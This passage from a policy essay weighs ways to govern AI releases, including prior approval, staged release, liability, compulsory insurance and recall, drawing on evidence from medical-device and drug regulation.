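Release is therefore worthwhile even though people should expect a loss at first. If nobody could reverse it, full release would be worth −0.38, and the authority should refuse it. In Gans's model, with a 26% chance of harm, it would be worth making an irreversible release to just under half of the potential users at first, to find out more.

The better assumption depends on the harm. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model helps novices grow viruses, but they can't learn there how chatbots will affect education because, as Gans notes, a chatbot that discourages some students may also give them new ways to learn. But people learn little from use unless somebody keeps records. Grennan and Town found that European hospitals learned practically nothing from using stents outside trials, and nobody systematically linked stents to patients'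 later outcomes. Learning from use also can't prevent a catastrophe if the catastrophe is the first sign of danger.

### Small firms, open models and other countries

Delay can also discourage companies from inventing things. Stern (2016), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first high-risk medical device of its kind spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in the FDA's approval process than later ones. She estimates that such a delay costs more than 7% of the total spent on bringing a device to market. The delay depended little on how novel the technology was, and it shrank when the FDA published clear guidelines on the evidence it wanted.

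Early entrants have an advantage in drugs, unlike in devices. In FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, Stern notes that drugs are more alike than devices and have a longer history of regulation. AI systems are at least as varied as devices, so the first AI agent of a new kind might also wait longest while the authority worked out what to require.

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) found that when the FDA moved an established type of medical device, such as soft contact lenses, from its strictest regulatory class to the middle one, patents and applications to the FDA rose by 140–315% compared with similar devices. The largest increases came from small firms with little experience of regulation. Companies in an industry survey put the average cost of meeting FDA requirements at $75 million in the strictest class and $24 million in the middle one, a difference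 that matters much more to a small firm. Serious injuries and other adverse events did not rise significantly.

The percentages are large partly because the starting numbers were small. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, which discusses an earlier version of the study, Fiedler reports an increase of 2.3 new devices a year from a base of 0.5. Fiedler also describes the results on adverse events as mixed and somewhat noisy. The FDA had been familiar with these devices for years before it relaxed the rules. The study therefore shows that approval can be expensive for small firms, but not that an authority could safely do without it for a new kind of AI.

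*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a reply to Hassett, predicts that large companies would survive delayed releases but start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers would not. It offers no measurements from AI, but the argument is plausible for developers that publish their models' weights. They can't charge for every copy, so they may earn too little to pay for a long review. They also can't promise to withdraw a model later, so an authority would want stronger evidence from them. An exemption for less capable models would protect most of these developers, but not those with the most capable open models, which the authority would have most reason to examine.

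Companies may also take their products elsewhere. Stent makers, many of them American, typically sold a new stent in Europe well before the FDA approved it. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the US and Britain in March 2023 but did not offer it in the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator had asked for more information. The companies did not have to move their research in either case.

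A rule about sales gives a laboratory little reason to move abroad, because foreign developers must also satisfy it to sell to the same customers. The reason to move is much stronger under a rule about training or internal use, since a laboratory could avoid the rule by moving and still sell to those customers. But only a rule about training or internal use would directly cover incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which happened before release.

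### Seven weeks in the lead

AI models go out of date much faster than drugs. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability. On this index, the median leading model between February 2024 and June 2026 kept its lead for about seven weeks. A review of six to ten months, as for drugs, would take about four to six times as long as that. Even a 30-day review would take more than half of the seven weeks.

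This comparison can exaggerate the cost because my example fixes the date when the model becomes obsolete. If every developer has to wait six months, each model's successor also arrives six months late, so the model still leads for seven weeks after release. The public is always six months behind, but progress continues at the same pace as long as the reviewers keep up.

Requiring proof in advance would hold back innovation more if developers need the revenue and experience from one model to build the next, because the pace of development would then slow.

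Review delays would also do more harm if some developers did not have to wait. A model that spent six months in review could be out of date by the time it was released if foreign competitors had already released better ones. Attackers might also use an unreviewed foreign model to find security holes while the companies they targeted were still waiting for an approved model that could help fix them.

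### Does approval create trust?

Supporters of strict rules reply that people adopt a technology more readily when they trust it. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulation is the foundation of innovation. Its best example is aviation. In 1959, an airline passenger in the US or Canada had a 1-in-25,000 chance of a fatal accident on each flight. In recent years, the chance in the US and EU has been about 1 in 29 million.

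Regulation surely contributed to this improvement, but so did better engines, navigation and weather forecasting, and Eguiluz and colleagues don't separate these causes. They also use "innovation" to mean only responsible innovation, so a harmful invention doesn't count, which settles part of the dispute by definition.

Grennan and Town estimate that the stent market would shrink significantly if Europe required no testing, because doctors would be less willing to use a product of unknown quality. Hospitals and banks might be similarly cautious about AI agents. Ordinary consumers seem less cautious, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launching without prior approval.

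There is less evidence that prior approval directs research towards safety. Rogers found that after the FDA largely stopped reviewing certain moderate-risk devices, safety-related patents increased and serious adverse events declined. He argues that complying with the FDA's rules had given manufacturers some protection against lawsuits, so they had more to gain from making their devices safer once they lost it. An AI authority might still encourage safety research by demanding evidence that developers cannot yet produce, but nobody has tested this.

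### Releasing a system in stages

An authority could also try to keep harm within a limit without requiring proof in advance. It could let a developer release a system to a small group and then to progressively larger ones. After N uses without serious harm, the highest rate not yet ruled out is about 3/N. If the next stage allows ten times as many uses, the expected number of serious harms at that rate is

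3/N × 10N = 30.

If the next stage allows only twice as many uses, the figure is 6. Neither figure depends on N, so the authority could choose how much harm to risk at each stage by deciding how quickly the system may spread. This fits bounded innovation well, because useful systems reach some people immediately and the evidence comes from real use.

The calculation depends on later users resembling earlier ones and on harm appearing before the next stage begins. Staged release therefore works poorly for harms that develop over years, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, and against attackers, who may not be among the first users. A system with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of helping to cause a pandemic would almost certainly pass every stage.

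Staged release gives developers less control when they publish a model's weights. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest, and reported no strong evidence of misuse before releasing the largest. If problems had appeared, it could have withheld the next size, but it could not have recalled the sizes already published.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

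In 1984, Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, described when liability works better than regulation. Liability has the advantage when companies know more than regulators about the risks they create. It is also usually cheaper to run, because courts act only after someone is harmed. Regulation has the advantage when a company could not pay for all the harm it might do, or would often avoid being sued.

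AI developers generally know more about their models than any authority does, which favours liability, but they could not pay for the worst harms. If a company worth $10 billion has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, removing that risk is worth $10 billion a year to society. The company can lose no more than it owns, so removing the risk saves it only $100 million a year in expected payments, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on doing so. Rogers's results fit this reasoning, since the safety improvements came mainly from larger firms, which were less able to escape large claims through bankruptcy.

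Developers may also escape liability for smaller harms, because a fraud victim may never learn which model the scammer used, or be able to prove that the fraud would have failed without it.

Liability can discourage innovation too. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after it emerged that product liability might be extended. According to The Regulatory Review's *Creating a Safe Testing Space for High-Risk AI*, Jon Truby and colleagues argue that strict liability, which makes a developer pay even if it was careful, would effectively ban AI that is difficult to test. They would let developers test such systems under official supervision without liability. Their proposal would remove a barrier to useful experiments, but somebody else would have to compensate anyone the experiments harmed.

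Compulsory insurance would help when a developer could not pay for the harm it caused. An insurer covering a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $10 billion loss would charge at least $10 million a year, so a developer that halved the risk could save about $5 million a year. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the developer's precautions. Insurance could work well for common losses such as mistaken payments, once insurers had seen enough claims to set a price.

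Rare disasters leave insurers with few claims to learn from, and a fault in one popular model could affect thousands of customers at once. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Even compulsory cover can have a limit. American nuclear reactor operators must contribute to a system that pays up to about $16 billion for an accident, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any losses above that.

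The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a way to extend liability to disasters too large to insure. If a smaller incident showed that a developer had risked such a disaster, a court could add punitive damages to reflect what might have happened. This would give developers a reason to prevent the disaster. The idea is promising for dangers that cause smaller incidents first, but a developer whose first serious incident was the disaster itself would not face those damages beforehand.

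### Incident reports and recall

Even strict approval systems rely on incident reports and recalls to correct their mistakes. Larouche and Yu cite an estimate that adverse reactions to medicines cause around 200,000 deaths a year in the EU, although those medicines require prior approval. An AI authority could allow release without prior proof and rely on reports and recalls alone.

Recall can be very fast for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, as Anthropic showed when it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Finding the problem is likely to take longer. For example, a fault might injure 12 people a week, and an authority might act after ten reports. If 91% of injuries were reported, as with wildlife collisions in aviation, the authority would act within a week. If only 5% were reported, it would take about 17 weeks to act, and about 200 people would be injured in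 that time.

Recall cannot retrieve published weights or stolen copies. It may also come too late if people already depend on the system. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to give up language models even after discovering that the models harmed learning. Withdrawing a model that hospitals use every day could injure patients, so an authority might hesitate to recall it even with good evidence of a fault.

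These methods are all weak against harms too large to compensate or reverse. A staged release may reveal nothing until the disaster happens, a court cannot collect enough money afterwards, and a recall cannot undo the damage. Such harms require some check beforehand, though not necessarily proof by the developer. The check could be a licence for the laboratory or a power for the authority to block models it has shown to be dangerous. But a power to block models does little when the evidence is inconclusive, which is likely to be common for dangers that nobody knows how to test.
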